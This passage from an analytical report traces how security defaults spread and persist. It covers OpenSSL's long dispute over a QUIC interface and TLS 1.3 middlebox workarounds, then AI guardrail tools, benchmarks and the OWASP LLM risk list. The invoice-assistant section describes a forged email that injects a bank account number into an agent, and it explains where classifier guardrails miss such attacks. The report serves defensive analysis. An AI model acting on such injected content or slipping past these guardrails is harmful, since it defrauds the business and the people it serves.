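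Parameterized queries still haven't eliminated SQL injection. In a joint alert with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) complained that manufacturers still shipped products with these flaws despite two decades of warnings and effective remedies. The alert followed attacks on a file-transfer product. The attacks affected 2,769 organizations and almost 95 million people, according to the security company Emsisoft, cited in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

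Firewalls might have contributed indirectly by making companies feel less need to repair their code. WhiteHat Security's *Website Security Statistics Report* (2013) combined a survey of 76 organizations with WhiteHat's tests of their websites. Of all the sites WhiteHat tested, 86% had at least one serious vulnerability, and on average their owners had fixed 61% of these flaws. The 55% of surveyed organizations that had a firewall in some stage of deployment had 11% more vulnerabilities than the rest, took 8% longer to fix them and fixed a smaller share.

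The same survey gives good reason to doubt that this means firewalls encouraged complacency. Organizations that used static analysis, which searches source code for flaws, had 15% more vulnerabilities and took 26% longer to fix them. Static analysis doesn't block attacks, so it offers much less of an excuse to leave flaws in place. Organizations with larger or more troubled websites may have bought more security tools of every kind. The sample was also small and is now more than thirteen years old.

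Runtime taint tracking, a close relative of information-flow control for agents, has spread much less than parameterized queries. It marks data from outside the program and blocks it from sensitive operations, such as database commands, until the program has checked it. Perl has had an optional version since the 1990s. Ruby had one too, but its developers deprecated it in 2019 and removed it in 2022.

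Taint tracking works inside the programming language, where a firewall doesn't operate. Its own difficulties seem more important. Every library that handles marked data has to preserve the marks, and someone must decide which checks are good enough to remove them. The defense misses an attack if a library loses a mark, and it stops a working program if a mark remains too long. By contrast, a framework can adopt parameterized queries in its database functions without requiring changes to other libraries.

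The payment-card rule may have put taint tracking at a small further disadvantage. A company could satisfy requirement 6.6 with an off-the-shelf firewall, while one that relied on taint tracking would have had to persuade its assessor that it qualified. But the rule covered only organizations that handled card data, and taint tracking remained uncommon elsewhere too.

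## How OpenSSL's interface affected the spread of new protocols

OpenSSL is a free library that programs use to encrypt their internet connections, and it has long been the usual choice in open-source software. Between 2019 and 2025, it had no supported interface that outside developers could use to build QUIC, a newer method of carrying web traffic. Several teams had working QUIC code and wanted to use OpenSSL, so the effect of a missing interface is easier to see here than in the history of antivirus or web firewalls.

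### What a TLS library does

Transport Layer Security (TLS) protects most web traffic. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers first exchange a set of messages called the handshake. The bank's server sends a certificate, a signed file that links the bank's web address to a cryptographic key. The browser checks the certificate, and the two sides agree on secret keys to encrypt everything that follows. Early versions of the protocol were called SSL, and many libraries still have SSL in their names.

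TLS code is hard to write safely, so most programs leave it to a library. A simple program calls one OpenSSL function to perform the handshake, another to send data and a third to receive it.

OpenSSL grew out of SSLeay, a library that two programmers in Australia began in 1995. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption at the time, so a free library from another country met a need. Other developers took over the code in late 1998 and renamed it OpenSSL. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, recalls on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that curl used SSLeay from the spring of 1998 and switched to OpenSSL when that project began. He describes OpenSSL's set of functions as "quirky, inconsistent and extremely large", and says it inherited many of them from SSLeay.

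Programmers had good reasons to accept OpenSSL's quirks. HAProxy's *State of SSL Stacks*, by the company behind a popular program for spreading traffic across servers, notes that most operating systems came with OpenSSL. Programs that used the system's copy received security fixes without any work by their own developers. The project also supported several versions at once, which gave users time to plan upgrades.

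### Programs that skipped the certificate check

A program that opens an encrypted connection must also check that the certificate is genuine and names the right server, because encryption achieves little if the computer at the other end belongs to a thief. Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, in *The most dangerous code in the world* (2012), found that many programs other than browsers did this badly or not at all. The faulty software included an Amazon library for its cloud service and the kits that Amazon and PayPal gave online shops for sending payment details. Edge (2012), reporting on the study for the Linux news site LWN, explained that the protocol code itself was mostly fine, but that developers were misusing the libraries because the interfaces were so confusing.

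curl, for example, has an option for checking the server's name. Setting it to 0 turned the check off, 1 checked only that the certificate contained some name, and 2, the default, checked that the name matched the server. Many programmers assumed the option was a simple switch and set it to TRUE, which the computer treats as 1, so they turned off most of the check they meant to turn on. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* called the interface "almost perversely bad", a criticism that Stenberg (2012) passed on to curl's other developers. Within a month, curl began to reject the value 1.

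Programmers who used OpenSSL had to do even more themselves. Until 2015 it had no function for comparing the name in a certificate with the server's name, so every application had to supply its own.

A careful programmer could check certificates properly with either library, but these interfaces made it easy to omit the check. The mistake was hard to notice because a connection without the check works normally until someone attacks it. Claude Code's hooks create a similar risk, because the action goes ahead when a script exits with code 1.

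### Heartbleed and the forks

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL. TLS has an optional heartbeat feature, in which one computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive that byte along with adjacent data from the server's memory, which could include passwords or the site's private key.

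The web server survey company Netcraft found the heartbeat feature enabled on 17.5% of SSL sites, which had about half a million certificates between them. *The Matter of Heartbleed* estimated that up to half of popular HTTPS sites were exposed. The estimates differ partly because Netcraft counted sites of every size, while the paper's figure is an upper limit for popular sites.

Owners of large sites installed the corrected version quickly. Two days after disclosure, 11% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites were still vulnerable. But an attacker who had already copied a private key could keep impersonating a site until its owner replaced and revoked the certificate. According to Dumitraș (2014), attacks began within a day, yet three weeks later more than 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been reissued and more than 87% had not been revoked.

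OpenSSL had very little money for a project so many companies relied on. Steve Marquess, who managed its finances, wrote in April that it typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. It also earned money from contract work, but had only one full-time developer. Before the end of the month, a dozen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had agreed to fund OpenSSL and other neglected projects through the Linux Foundation.

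Heartbleed also led to two forks. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, started LibreSSL from OpenSSL 1.0.1 and removed a lot of old code. They kept a version of the old interface and added a simpler one, libtls, but applications need significant changes to use it. Apple builds the copy of curl in macOS with LibreSSL, but Linux distributions rarely package LibreSSL.

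Google made BoringSSL for its own products, including Android. BoringSSL has no numbered releases, and its interface changes often, so anyone else who uses it has to keep up with Google's latest code. HAProxy supported BoringSSL for a time but dropped it because HAProxy maintains each of its long-term versions for years. In 2019 Amazon started AWS-LC, a fork of BoringSSL with regular releases and a more stable interface.

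OpenSSL remained the usual choice after the worst bug in its history. Installing a corrected version took much less work than changing libraries, and the new funding gave users a reason to expect improvement. The forks were poor substitutes for many users, since one was hard to get on Linux and the other had no stable versions. But the forks' developers could now add functions without OpenSSL's agreement, which became important when QUIC arrived.

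### What QUIC needs from a TLS library

Web traffic traditionally uses the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which delivers data in order and resends any that is lost. TLS runs on top of TCP as a separate layer. QUIC, which Google began developing in 2012, combines the functions of both. It can carry several independent streams of data over one connection, so a lost packet from one image doesn't hold up the rest of a page. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, published QUIC as RFC 9000 in May 2021. HTTP/3, the latest version of the web's main protocol, runs over QUIC.

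QUIC uses the TLS handshake but replaces the rest of TLS. Over TCP, the library wraps its handshake messages and the application's data in units called records, encrypts them, and produces bytes that are ready for the network. A QUIC program puts the handshake messages in its own packets and does the encryption itself. It therefore needs four things from the library:

- handshake messages without the usual wrapping
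- a way to pass the other computer's messages back in the same form
- the secret keys, as soon as each stage of the handshake produces them
- a place in the handshake for QUIC's own settings, such as how much data each side will accept.

OpenSSL had the keys and messages in memory, but its interface gave programs no supported way to get them, much as today's guardrail hooks don't expose a model's activations. Google added functions for this to BoringSSL. A QUIC program gives BoringSSL a list of the program's own functions, and BoringSSL calls one whenever it has a message to send or a new key to provide. Independent QUIC projects soon adopted this interface.

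### Why OpenSSL declined the interface

In April 2019, Todd Short of Akamai, a company that delivers web content, proposed adding a version of BoringSSL's interface to OpenSSL. The proposal, known to developers by its number, 8797, was fewer than 2,000 lines long and would have let existing QUIC programs work with OpenSSL.

In February 2020, OpenSSL's management committee put off a decision on the proposed QUIC interface for three main reasons (OpenSSL, 2020). The QUIC standard was unfinished, so the interface might need to change. OpenSSL promised to keep its published functions stable, so it might have to support a poor design "for a very long time". Its developers were also busy with version 3.0, a major redesign that they expected to finish that year. OpenSSL suggested that projects eager to use the interface test it in their own experimental builds.

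These were reasonable concerns in 2020. BoringSSL did change its interface, splitting the function that delivers keys into two, and programs that support several libraries now have to handle both forms. Google could make such a change freely because it had not promised outsiders a stable interface. OpenSSL had many users, so any mistake would do more harm, which was a reason to add new functions slowly.

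Version 3.0 came out in September 2021, well behind schedule. By then the QUIC standard had been complete for four months, so the first and third reasons no longer applied. The committee nevertheless rejected the proposal for good in October. OpenSSL's *OMC Release Requirements* announced that the project would write a complete QUIC implementation of its own over two or three releases, and that compatibility with proposal 8797 was "a non-goal". The first release would contain only a client (the side that starts a connection), which would handle one stream at a time.

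OpenSSL (2021) explained the decision the following month. Many of its users wanted to choose a protocol when a program runs, without major changes to their code. Most existing applications used a single stream, and OpenSSL wanted to make it easy for them to move to QUIC. It also promised to add an interface for outside QUIC projects later, and argued that building its own implementation first would show whether that interface was good enough to support for years. In the meantime, those projects could use existing patches.

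This plan favored people who already used OpenSSL's ordinary functions. OpenSSL's *QUIC requirements* lists the kinds of application the plan was meant to serve, starting with simple clients and servers. It also says that developers of high-performance servers "don't want to throw away what they've got". OpenSSL was trying to spare its users the work of switching to a new protocol, which is a sensible aim for the maintainer of a standard. But the plan doesn't explain why those users' needs required years of delay for everyone who already had a QUIC implementation.

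Critics thought OpenSSL didn't need to write its own QUIC library. In *The QUIC API OpenSSL will not provide* (daniel.haxx.se, 2021), Stenberg pointed out that several good ones already existed and that OpenSSL had struggled to finish version 3.0. HAProxy argued that writing a transport protocol takes very different skills from writing a cryptographic library. Neither was neutral, since Stenberg has worked for wolfSSL, which makes a competing library, and HAProxy had already invested in the rejected interface. Their prediction about the workload was still largely correct.

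### What other projects did instead

By then, Microsoft and Akamai had stopped waiting for OpenSSL to add the interface. In March 2021 they announced QuicTLS, a fork that added it and otherwise followed OpenSSL closely. QuicTLS soon became the usual library for QUIC projects that would otherwise have used OpenSSL. Other libraries had modeled their functions on OpenSSL's for two decades, but for QUIC, LibreSSL, wolfSSL and AWS-LC also adopted interfaces in the style of Google's BoringSSL.

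A fork solved the technical problem but was difficult to distribute. Few Linux distributions packaged QuicTLS, so website operators had to build and install it themselves and watch for security fixes. In *Any intent to maintain quictls ?*, HAProxy's maintainer, Willy Tarreau, asked Debian's packagers whether they would maintain it and warned that the alternative might be "self-maintenance". According to daniel.haxx.se, Debian later tried to bring HTTP/3 to curl by building it with GnuTLS, an unrelated library, instead.

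Developers of the web server NGINX found a way to support QUIC without changing OpenSSL. OpenSSL has a debugging feature that reports a connection's secret keys so that developers can decode recorded traffic, and NGINX's developers used it to obtain the keys that QUIC needed. They explained that the alternative libraries were less widely adopted and that installing one on every server wasn't feasible for everyone. HAProxy's developers copied the method. It worked only on servers and didn't support 0-RTT, a feature that lets a returning visitor send a request in the first message.

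HAProxy's developers also considered leaving OpenSSL's interface altogether, but stayed because of the work involved in changing. They decided that the features of GnuTLS and Mbed TLS "did not justify the amount of up-front work". Rustls, a library written in the safer programming language Rust, would also have required extensive rewriting, and its compatibility layer for OpenSSL programs was too incomplete to help. The developers gave no figures for the work or the benefits of switching.

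HAProxy had a second reason to consider other libraries, because OpenSSL 3.0 was much slower on large machines. The new design let programs change the list of available algorithms while running, so processor cores often had to wait for one another before reading the list. On a 64-core server, HAProxy measured about 48,000 new connections a second with OpenSSL 1.1.1, 21,000 with version 3.0, and 42,500 with versions 3.1 to 3.4. AWS-LC reached 63,000, though the test ran on Amazon's own processors, which the company had tuned the library for.

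HAProxy now offers packages built with AWS-LC, as its *Fresh from AWS re:Invent* describes. The move was practical because AWS-LC descends from OpenSSL and most of HAProxy's code works with both. When OpenSSL's implementation became too slow, HAProxy could therefore replace it and keep most of the interface.

### What OpenSSL 3.5 changed

OpenSSL added its own QUIC client in version 3.2, released in November 2023. In February 2025, Stenberg reported that in curl tests the client was up to four times slower than ngtcp2, an independent QUIC library, and used up to 25 times as much memory. By January 2026, it still measured up to three times slower and used up to 20 times as much memory. Curl's developers then removed support for it, and daniel.haxx.se's *More HTTP/3 focus, one backend less* also criticized the client's interface for still lacking controls that curl needed.

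The more important change came on April 8, 2025, almost exactly six years after Short's proposal. OpenSSL (2025) announced that version 3.5 could act as a QUIC server and, separately, that it supported QUIC implementations from other projects, including their use of 0-RTT.

The new interface does the same job as BoringSSL's but isn't compatible with it. With BoringSSL's, the QUIC program passes incoming handshake messages to the library, while with OpenSSL's, the library fetches them from the program. OpenSSL told Stenberg that it had based the design on how its library connects to its own QUIC code. Before the release, ngtcp2's lead developer said he had no plans to support an interface that was "inferior than what we have proposed 6 years ago". The interface lacked 0-RTT at the time, but OpenSSL added it two weeks later, and ngtcp2 added support for the interface within a few months.

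The first version also had a bug that could erase QUIC's settings when a server hosted several websites. Kandaurov's *QUIC* (2025) reports that NGINX turned the new interface off by default until a fix arrived. HAProxy would not build with it. NGINX's *Support for QUIC and HTTP/3* now recommends OpenSSL 3.5.1 or later.

In 2026 many operators can use QUIC with the OpenSSL that comes with their system. In January the maintainers of Docker's packaged version of HAProxy enabled QUIC because Debian and Alpine Linux both included OpenSSL 3.5 (yosifkit, 2026, *Add QUIC to 3.2+*). OpenSSL will support version 3.5 until April 2030, so its interface should stay available for some time.

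Some problems caused by the long disagreement remain. Apache Traffic Server, a program for storing and forwarding web content, uses a QUIC library that still relies on BoringSSL's functions. In *HTTP/3 support via OpenSSL 3.5*, bneradt (2026) proposed a layer of code to translate between BoringSSL's interface and OpenSSL's. QuicTLS has lost much of its purpose. Weinelt, in *haproxy*, removed it from one Linux distribution's HAProxy package on the grounds that development had ended in April 2025, although HAProxy has continued to test against a separate QuicTLS repository. OpenSSL 3.5 also hasn't solved the speed problem. In *Awesome article, some return from the field*, Tarreau (2026) reported that OpenSSL 3.5 was roughly 4.5 times slower than version 1.1.1 in HAProxy's test of traffic encrypted on both sides.

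### How much the missing interface mattered

OpenSSL lacked a usable QUIC interface for almost four years after the QUIC standard was finished. In January 2021 James Snell, a Node.js developer, asked the OpenSSL committee to reconsider supporting one. He wrote in *Revisiting quic api support* (2021) that the gap was "causing delays" for Node.js and other platforms. Snell and the NGINX and HAProxy teams all wanted QUIC and named OpenSSL as the obstacle, so lack of interest can't explain the delay in their projects.

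QUIC still spread elsewhere without the missing interface. Chrome uses BoringSSL and Firefox has its own TLS library, so browsers didn't need OpenSSL. Large hosting companies could build and maintain a different library. The delay mainly affected smaller operators and tools such as curl, which depend on what a Linux distribution provides. Nobody seems to have measured how many more of them would have adopted HTTP/3 if the interface had been available earlier.

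The case for calling this harmful lock-in by Liebowitz and Margolis's test is stronger than in the history of antivirus. A working alternative existed by 2019, several independent projects had tried it, and merging it would have taken far less work than a complete QUIC implementation. But OpenSSL would have had to maintain the interface long term, while other projects received most of the benefit. The decision also came from a small committee with other priorities. It affected so many people because they depended on OpenSSL, but that dependence didn't force the committee to reject the interface.

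### Devices that broke TLS 1.3

Even when both ends of a connection support a new protocol, equipment between them can block it. Companies and mobile networks often install middleboxes, devices such as firewalls that inspect passing traffic. The developers of these devices sometimes assume that future messages will look like current ones. If enough devices rely on the same part of a protocol staying fixed, nobody can change that part without breaking connections, a problem engineers call ossification.

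During trials in 2017 of TLS 1.3, a major redesign, some middleboxes refused connections because the new version had dropped several old fields and messages. Security Boulevard's *You Can Now Help Identify Middleboxes Holding Back TLS 1.3 Adoption* (2017) points out that the earlier standard had never required this. Nick Sullivan of Cloudflare put part of the blame on the design of TLS, because developers build "to the reality of the protocol" and not to its specification.

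In one early Chrome trial, the share of failed handshakes with a server that supported TLS 1.3 rose from 1.7% to 7.7%. In October 2017, Rescorla's *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues* reported that the increase in failures was minimal at Facebook, about 1.5% in Firefox and about 3.4% in Chrome. The three companies had used different methods and tested different groups of users, so the differences between their results mean little. But even a 1.5% increase was too much for a browser, because users would see websites stop working after an update.

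One option was to retry each failed connection with TLS 1.2. In *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues*, a reply on the same mailing list, security journalist Hanno Böck objected that an attacker could make the first attempt fail and so force two computers that both supported TLS 1.3 to use the older version. He argued that this would make all of the new version's security advantages "irrelevant", and that the makers of faulty devices would have no visible reason to repair them.

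The designers instead disguised TLS 1.3 as TLS 1.2. TLS 1.3 encrypts the server's certificate, which caused problems with some middleboxes that checked for it. TLS 1.2 also leaves the certificate out when two computers resume an earlier session, so the designers made every new handshake look like a resumed one. The client fills an obsolete session field with a meaningless value, and the server repeats it. Both sides can send an old message that no longer has a function. The main version field says 1.2, and the client lists the versions it supports in an extension, an optional field that older software should ignore.

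Rescorla's *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* reports that an undisguised draft of TLS 1.3 failed between 1.22 and 1.43 percentage points more often than TLS 1.2, while a version disguised as TLS 1.2 showed no significant difference. Chrome 65 and Firefox 60 then turned TLS 1.3 on for everyone. TLS 1.3's share of Cloudflare's connections rose from 0.06% in December 2017 to between 5% and 6% in May 2018. A few devices still caused problems. Chrome's *Intent to Implement and Ship* warned that users behind certain Cisco firewalls would lose their connections to TLS 1.3 servers until Cisco released a fix.

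Making TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2 didn't weaken the cryptography, but it left useless fields in a protocol that computers may use for decades. QUIC encrypts most of what a middlebox might inspect, so its designers didn't need to imitate TLS 1.2. *Prohibit TLS 1.3 middlebox compatibility mode* (2020) proposed banning the imitation in QUIC, and the final standard did so.

### How GREASE keeps extension points usable

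David Benjamin, a Google engineer who works on BoringSSL, proposed GREASE (Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility), a way to catch such faults earlier. The IETF published it as RFC 8701 in January 2020.

A TLS client begins a connection by sending lists of the versions, encryption methods and extensions it supports. A server should ignore any entry it doesn't recognize, but a badly written server may reject the whole message. Developers can easily miss this fault because it causes no trouble until someone introduces a new entry. By then the faulty software may be running on thousands of machines.

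GREASE reserves a set of values that will never have a meaning, such as the two-byte extension values 0A0A, 1A1A and so on up to FAFA. A client picks some of these at random and adds them to its lists. The server should ignore them and continue normally. If it can't, it fails immediately, probably while its developer is still testing it with Chrome and has to fix it before release.

GREASE depends on a widely used client sending the reserved values, since developers could ignore failures that affect almost nobody. It also protects only the parts of a message where those values appear. Random entries in a list would not have revealed that some middleboxes required an obsolete field, because clients were still sending that field. GREASE also fails if software recognizes the reserved values and ignores only those, so the standard requires servers to treat them like any other unknown value.

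## How AI guardrail tools spread and what now depends on them

No open-source AI guardrail has become the default choice the way OpenSSL did. NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI both have regular users, but developers install LiteLLM far more often than either. LiteLLM can run guardrails, though most developers probably adopt it because it lets them call many companies' models through one interface.

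### What download counts measure

Python developers usually install packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), which records each download. The figures below come from pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails*, Ecosyste.ms, DepScope's *guardrails-ai* and PyPI Stats' *llamafirewall*. These sites republish PyPI's records but don't all count downloads the same way.

| Package | Purpose | Downloads | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
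| LiteLLM | Gateway to many models, with optional guardrails | 101.6 million in a month | May 2026 |
| NeMo Guardrails | NVIDIA's guardrail toolkit | 479,164 in 30 days | Early December 2026 |
| Guardrails AI | Framework for checking and correcting a model's inputs and outputs | About 54,000 in a week | Spring 2026 |
| LlamaFirewall | Meta's framework for running several security scanners | 6,256 in a month | May 2026 |

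LiteLLM had 564,712 monthly downloads in mid-2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *litellm*, so its downloads grew about 180-fold in two years. NeMo Guardrails has grown more slowly. It had 72,290 weekly downloads in April 2026, according to DepScope's *nemoguardrails*, and the December figure works out to about 112,000.

These download counts greatly exceed the number of users. Many companies automatically install a fresh copy of every package each time they build or test their software. A company that runs 100 such builds a day adds 3,000 downloads a month, so 160 companies like that could account for all of NeMo Guardrails' downloads. Some organizations also keep mirrors, which are complete copies of PyPI. According to PyPI Stats, mirrors cause a jump in downloads whenever a package has a new release.

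Daily download counts can be uneven. pepy.tech's *pydantic-ai-shields* lists 246,634 downloads of this little-known package in 30 days, about half as many as NeMo Guardrails, but only about 2,900 on the last day. That rate would give 87,000 a month. A change in one large user's builds could cause such a swing.

The table omits Llama Guard because developers download the model from sites other than PyPI or rent it from a host, so a PyPI count for it would be close to meaningless.

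Over the last quarter, about 93% of NeMo Guardrails downloads were of version 0.21.0 or later, according to pepy.tech. About 3% were of two older versions released before the toolkit had rails for tool calls, so most copies in use can check tool calls if someone configures them to. Versions 0.21.0 and 0.23.0 together made up 43% of downloads, and each was the last version before a change that forced some users to rewrite code. Some of those users may be putting off the work, but 0.23.0 may also have been the newest version for part of the quarter, which would have raised its share.

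Unless the user opts out, the library reports to NVIDIA each time a program loads it. The report includes the number of rails on user input, model output, retrieved passages, tool calls and tool results, and the number of Colang flows the developer wrote. It has no lasting identifier, so NVIDIA can count running programs but not companies. NVIDIA says it will share adoption trends, which, unlike download counts, could show how many deployments check tool calls as well as text.

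### Who owns the tools

Agent Security Index lists 102 products for securing AI agents and marks 28 of them, including six of its 17 guardrail products, as acquired or owned by a parent company. Lakera Guard is now Check Point AI Guardrails, and CalypsoAI's product is now F5 AI Guardrails. SentinelOne owns Prompt Security, and CrowdStrike bought Pangea, which makes AI Guard. All four buyers already sold firewalls or antivirus-style products to corporate security departments, so many customers can add an AI guardrail from a supplier they already use.

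Five of the 17 guardrail products are wholly or partly open source, and two of those are no longer being developed. The startup Laiyer AI created LLM Guard, a set of scanners for prompts and replies. Protect AI bought Laiyer in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. The maintainers archived LLM Guard on July 9, 2026, and said they no longer develop or maintain it. Vigil, a scanner for prompt injection, has had no new code since January 2024.

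Guardrails AI also has a new owner, but it still has an open-source version. The other two, NeMo Guardrails and Meta's Purple Llama, belong to companies that make their money elsewhere. Five projects are too few to establish a pattern, but this is roughly what one would expect if free guardrails can't easily earn enough to cover their maintenance.

Users can keep running an archived project, and its license lets anyone fork it. It is harder to keep the scanners current as attackers change their wording. A company could easily run LLM Guard for years without noticing that it catches fewer and fewer attacks.

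### What other systems rely on

Red Hat includes NeMo Guardrails in OpenShift AI without requiring an NVIDIA subscription. Its inclusion is stronger evidence of acceptance than a download count because Red Hat has to support the software for paying customers, but it doesn't show how many of those customers turn it on.

Some guardrails depend on Colang, NVIDIA's language for writing guardrail rules, much more than others. In Red Hat's introductory example, the Colang file contains only a comment, because the built-in checks for email addresses, people's names and words such as "password" need just a few lines of ordinary configuration. A second example limits messages to 100 words. A Python function counts the words, and a short Colang flow calls it and picks the reply. Most of that rule could be reused in another toolkit, but a company that has written dozens of dialogue flows would have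 much more to redo.

NVIDIA's toolkit supports versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the Colang language, and as of May 2026 the older version was still the default.

Red Hat also connects NeMo Guardrails to its MCP Gateway, which passes tool calls from agents to tools. An administrator can write a set of rails once and apply it to many agents. This saves work, but a change to the gateway's format or behavior affects all of those agents at once.

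Companies also come to depend on a classifier's hazard categories. A company that has used Llama Guard for a year may have logs, alerts and monthly reports organized by its fourteen categories. None of those categories is for a payment to an account number that came from an email, so that failure has no obvious place in the reports. OpenAI's free moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, and a company that switches between the two classifiers has to decide which old categories correspond to which new ones.

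Researchers also build on the existing classifiers. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a safety system for small language models that uses Llama Prompt Guard 2 as one of three checks on each request. The paper studies how to coordinate the checks and deliberately adds no new way of detecting attacks. When the researchers stopped passing retrieved reference material to the check on the model's reply, that check's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, although the checking mechanism hadn't changed. The experiment covered single questions with no tools, but it illustrates how much accuracy a check can lose when its interface leaves out relevant information.

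### The work of changing the invoice assistant

Suppose the small company from the earlier example runs Llama Guard on the bookkeeper's requests, the incoming emails and the assistant's replies, and wants to switch to Qwen3Guard. A developer would have to install the new model and rewrite the function that calls the model and reads its output. Qwen3Guard also has a middle grade for controversial content, so someone must decide whether to block messages that receive it. The developer should then test the new model on the company's own messages. Labeling 500 of them at a minute each takes a little over eight hours.

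Suppose the company wants to block payments to any account number taken from an email. The assistant has four tools, and each must attach origin labels to its results, accept labeled values, or both. The harness must keep the labels attached as values pass between tools.

The supplier database also needs to store the label with the account number. If the assistant saves the forged number there without its label, next month's supplier lookup will return it as one of the company's own records, and the rule will accept it.

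Nobody seems to have published measurements of this work, so the following are rough guesses for one developer who knows the system.

| Task | Another classifier | A rule that uses data origins |
|---|---|---|
| Install the model and change the code that calls it | 1–2 days | None |
| Change the four tools | None | 4–8 days |
| Store origins in the supplier database | None | 2–3 days |
| Make the harness carry labels | None | 5–10 days |
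| Agree on categories, rules and exceptions | 1 day | 3–5 days |
| Test ordinary work and attacks | 2 days | 5–10 days |
| Total | 4–5 days | 19–36 days |

AI coding agents could do much of the programming faster in both cases. They would help less with deciding which exceptions to allow.

The second change takes perhaps four to seven times as long, mostly because of the way the agent passes values around. Having installed Llama Guard adds hardly any of that time. The company could leave the classifier where it is, and a company with no guardrail would need nearly the same changes to its tools, database and harness.

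Llama Guard could still influence the decision indirectly. If a manager has one week of a developer's time for security, that is enough for a better classifier but not for origin labels. The company might sensibly choose the smaller job every year and never start on origin labels.

A cheaper option than either is for the company to remove the assistant's tool for changing bank details, which would take an hour or so, and have the bookkeeper make those changes by hand. The assistant would also have to pay only the accounts on file, even if an invoice lists a different one. This is probably the best choice for a business whose suppliers change banks a few times a year.

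### What guardrail benchmarks reward

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's new guardrail for its customer-facing agents. The guardrail checks the customer's message before the agent runs and the agent's answer before the customer receives it, but it doesn't inspect what the agent does in between. Because the project is new, the difficulty of switching from an older system can't explain this design.

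Uber's engineers chose this arrangement to defend against customers who type malicious or irrelevant requests. They assumed that an attacker couldn't alter the agent's tools or the documents it retrieves. Checking the customer's input and the agent's output is a reasonable defense against that threat. Their choice suggests that the format persists partly because it suits a common problem.

The system uses lists of what each agent should and shouldn't handle. A language model drafts the list of permitted requests from the agent's code, and the engineers extend it using real traffic. Maintaining lists of approved programs was a major obstacle to allowlisting on PCs, so automating some of that work could make allowlisting much more practical for agents.

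Pal and colleagues also built PAGE, a benchmark for comparing guardrails of this kind. Their system was 95.9% accurate on it, compared with 85.7% for a general language-model guardrail, and it wrongly approved 4.7% of cases, compared with 25.0%. These improvements are large, but the same team designed the test.

PAGE contains users' messages and agents' answers, so an unmodified text classifier can run on it. Because it has no tools and no data values to trace, it can't be used to evaluate a rule about data origins. In the invoice example, the bookkeeper's request and the assistant's reply would both look proper, so a high score on PAGE wouldn't show whether a product could stop the forged email.

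Other benchmarks run agents with tools, so buyers aren't limited to text tests, but text tests take less work to build and run. Anyone with a few thousand labeled messages can rank twenty classifiers in an afternoon, whereas a test of origin labels requires a working agent with each defense built into it.

### The OWASP list and compliance rules

Security teams often start from lists of common risks. On August 3, OWASP (2026), the nonprofit behind the Core Rule Set for web firewalls, published a new edition of its Top 10 for applications that use language models. Hundreds of contributors drew on thousands of reported incidents to produce it. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency.

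Prompt injection has held first place in all three editions, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded cases. The ranking probably helps companies that sell prompt injection filters, since a buyer can match the product's name to the top item on the list.

The new edition also gives buyers a reason to look beyond filters. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, according to Constantin's *The hardest AI security problems* (2026). The term means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires, as when the invoice assistant can change bank details. The remedy is to take that tool away. Blake (2026), in *AI Security Moves to Blast Radius Containment*, reads the edition as a shift from preventing attacks to limiting their damage, but still treats input and output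 filters as basic equipment.

Commercial interests don't seem to explain the change in the ranking. F5, which sells one of the acquired guardrails, became a sponsor of OWASP's AI security project, but OWASP (2026) announced the sponsorship in September, a month after the new list came out.

A list like this has more influence once auditors use it. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) matches 51 AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 other frameworks, including the EU AI Act and frameworks from the US standards agency NIST and the international standards body ISO. A compliance officer can look up prompt injection there and find the controls an auditor may ask about. The *AI Exchange*, a separate OWASP guide, claims to have shaped an ISO standard on AI security and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act.

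Even so, AI has no obvious equivalent yet of the payment-card rule that calls for an automated defense in front of a website. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks but leaves the choice of defense to the developer. A company could meet that requirement with origin labels, tight permissions, filters or some combination of these.

Suppliers' advice is often more specific. Blake reports that Google's security framework recommends inspecting a model's inputs and outputs with a dedicated AI firewall, which Google sells as Model Armor. If a large customer copied that advice into its purchasing requirements, every bidder would need a text filter, even those with a stronger defense elsewhere in the system. Official standards could have the same effect if their final wording specifies where to put the defense, as the payment-card standard does.

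### The LiteLLM compromise

On March 24, 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. The malware searched the computer for passwords, cloud credentials and encryption keys and sent them to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran when building new releases. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a wider campaign that began when attackers compromised Trivy on March 19.

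Accounts of the damage differ. LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) later gave two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are the most credible because PyPI runs the index and removed the files. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* also supports a longer exposure, as its timeline shows FutureSearch discovering the malware at 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the first upload.

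Many developers got LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions to be installed. Someone who installed an agent framework could therefore receive the malware without having heard of LiteLLM.

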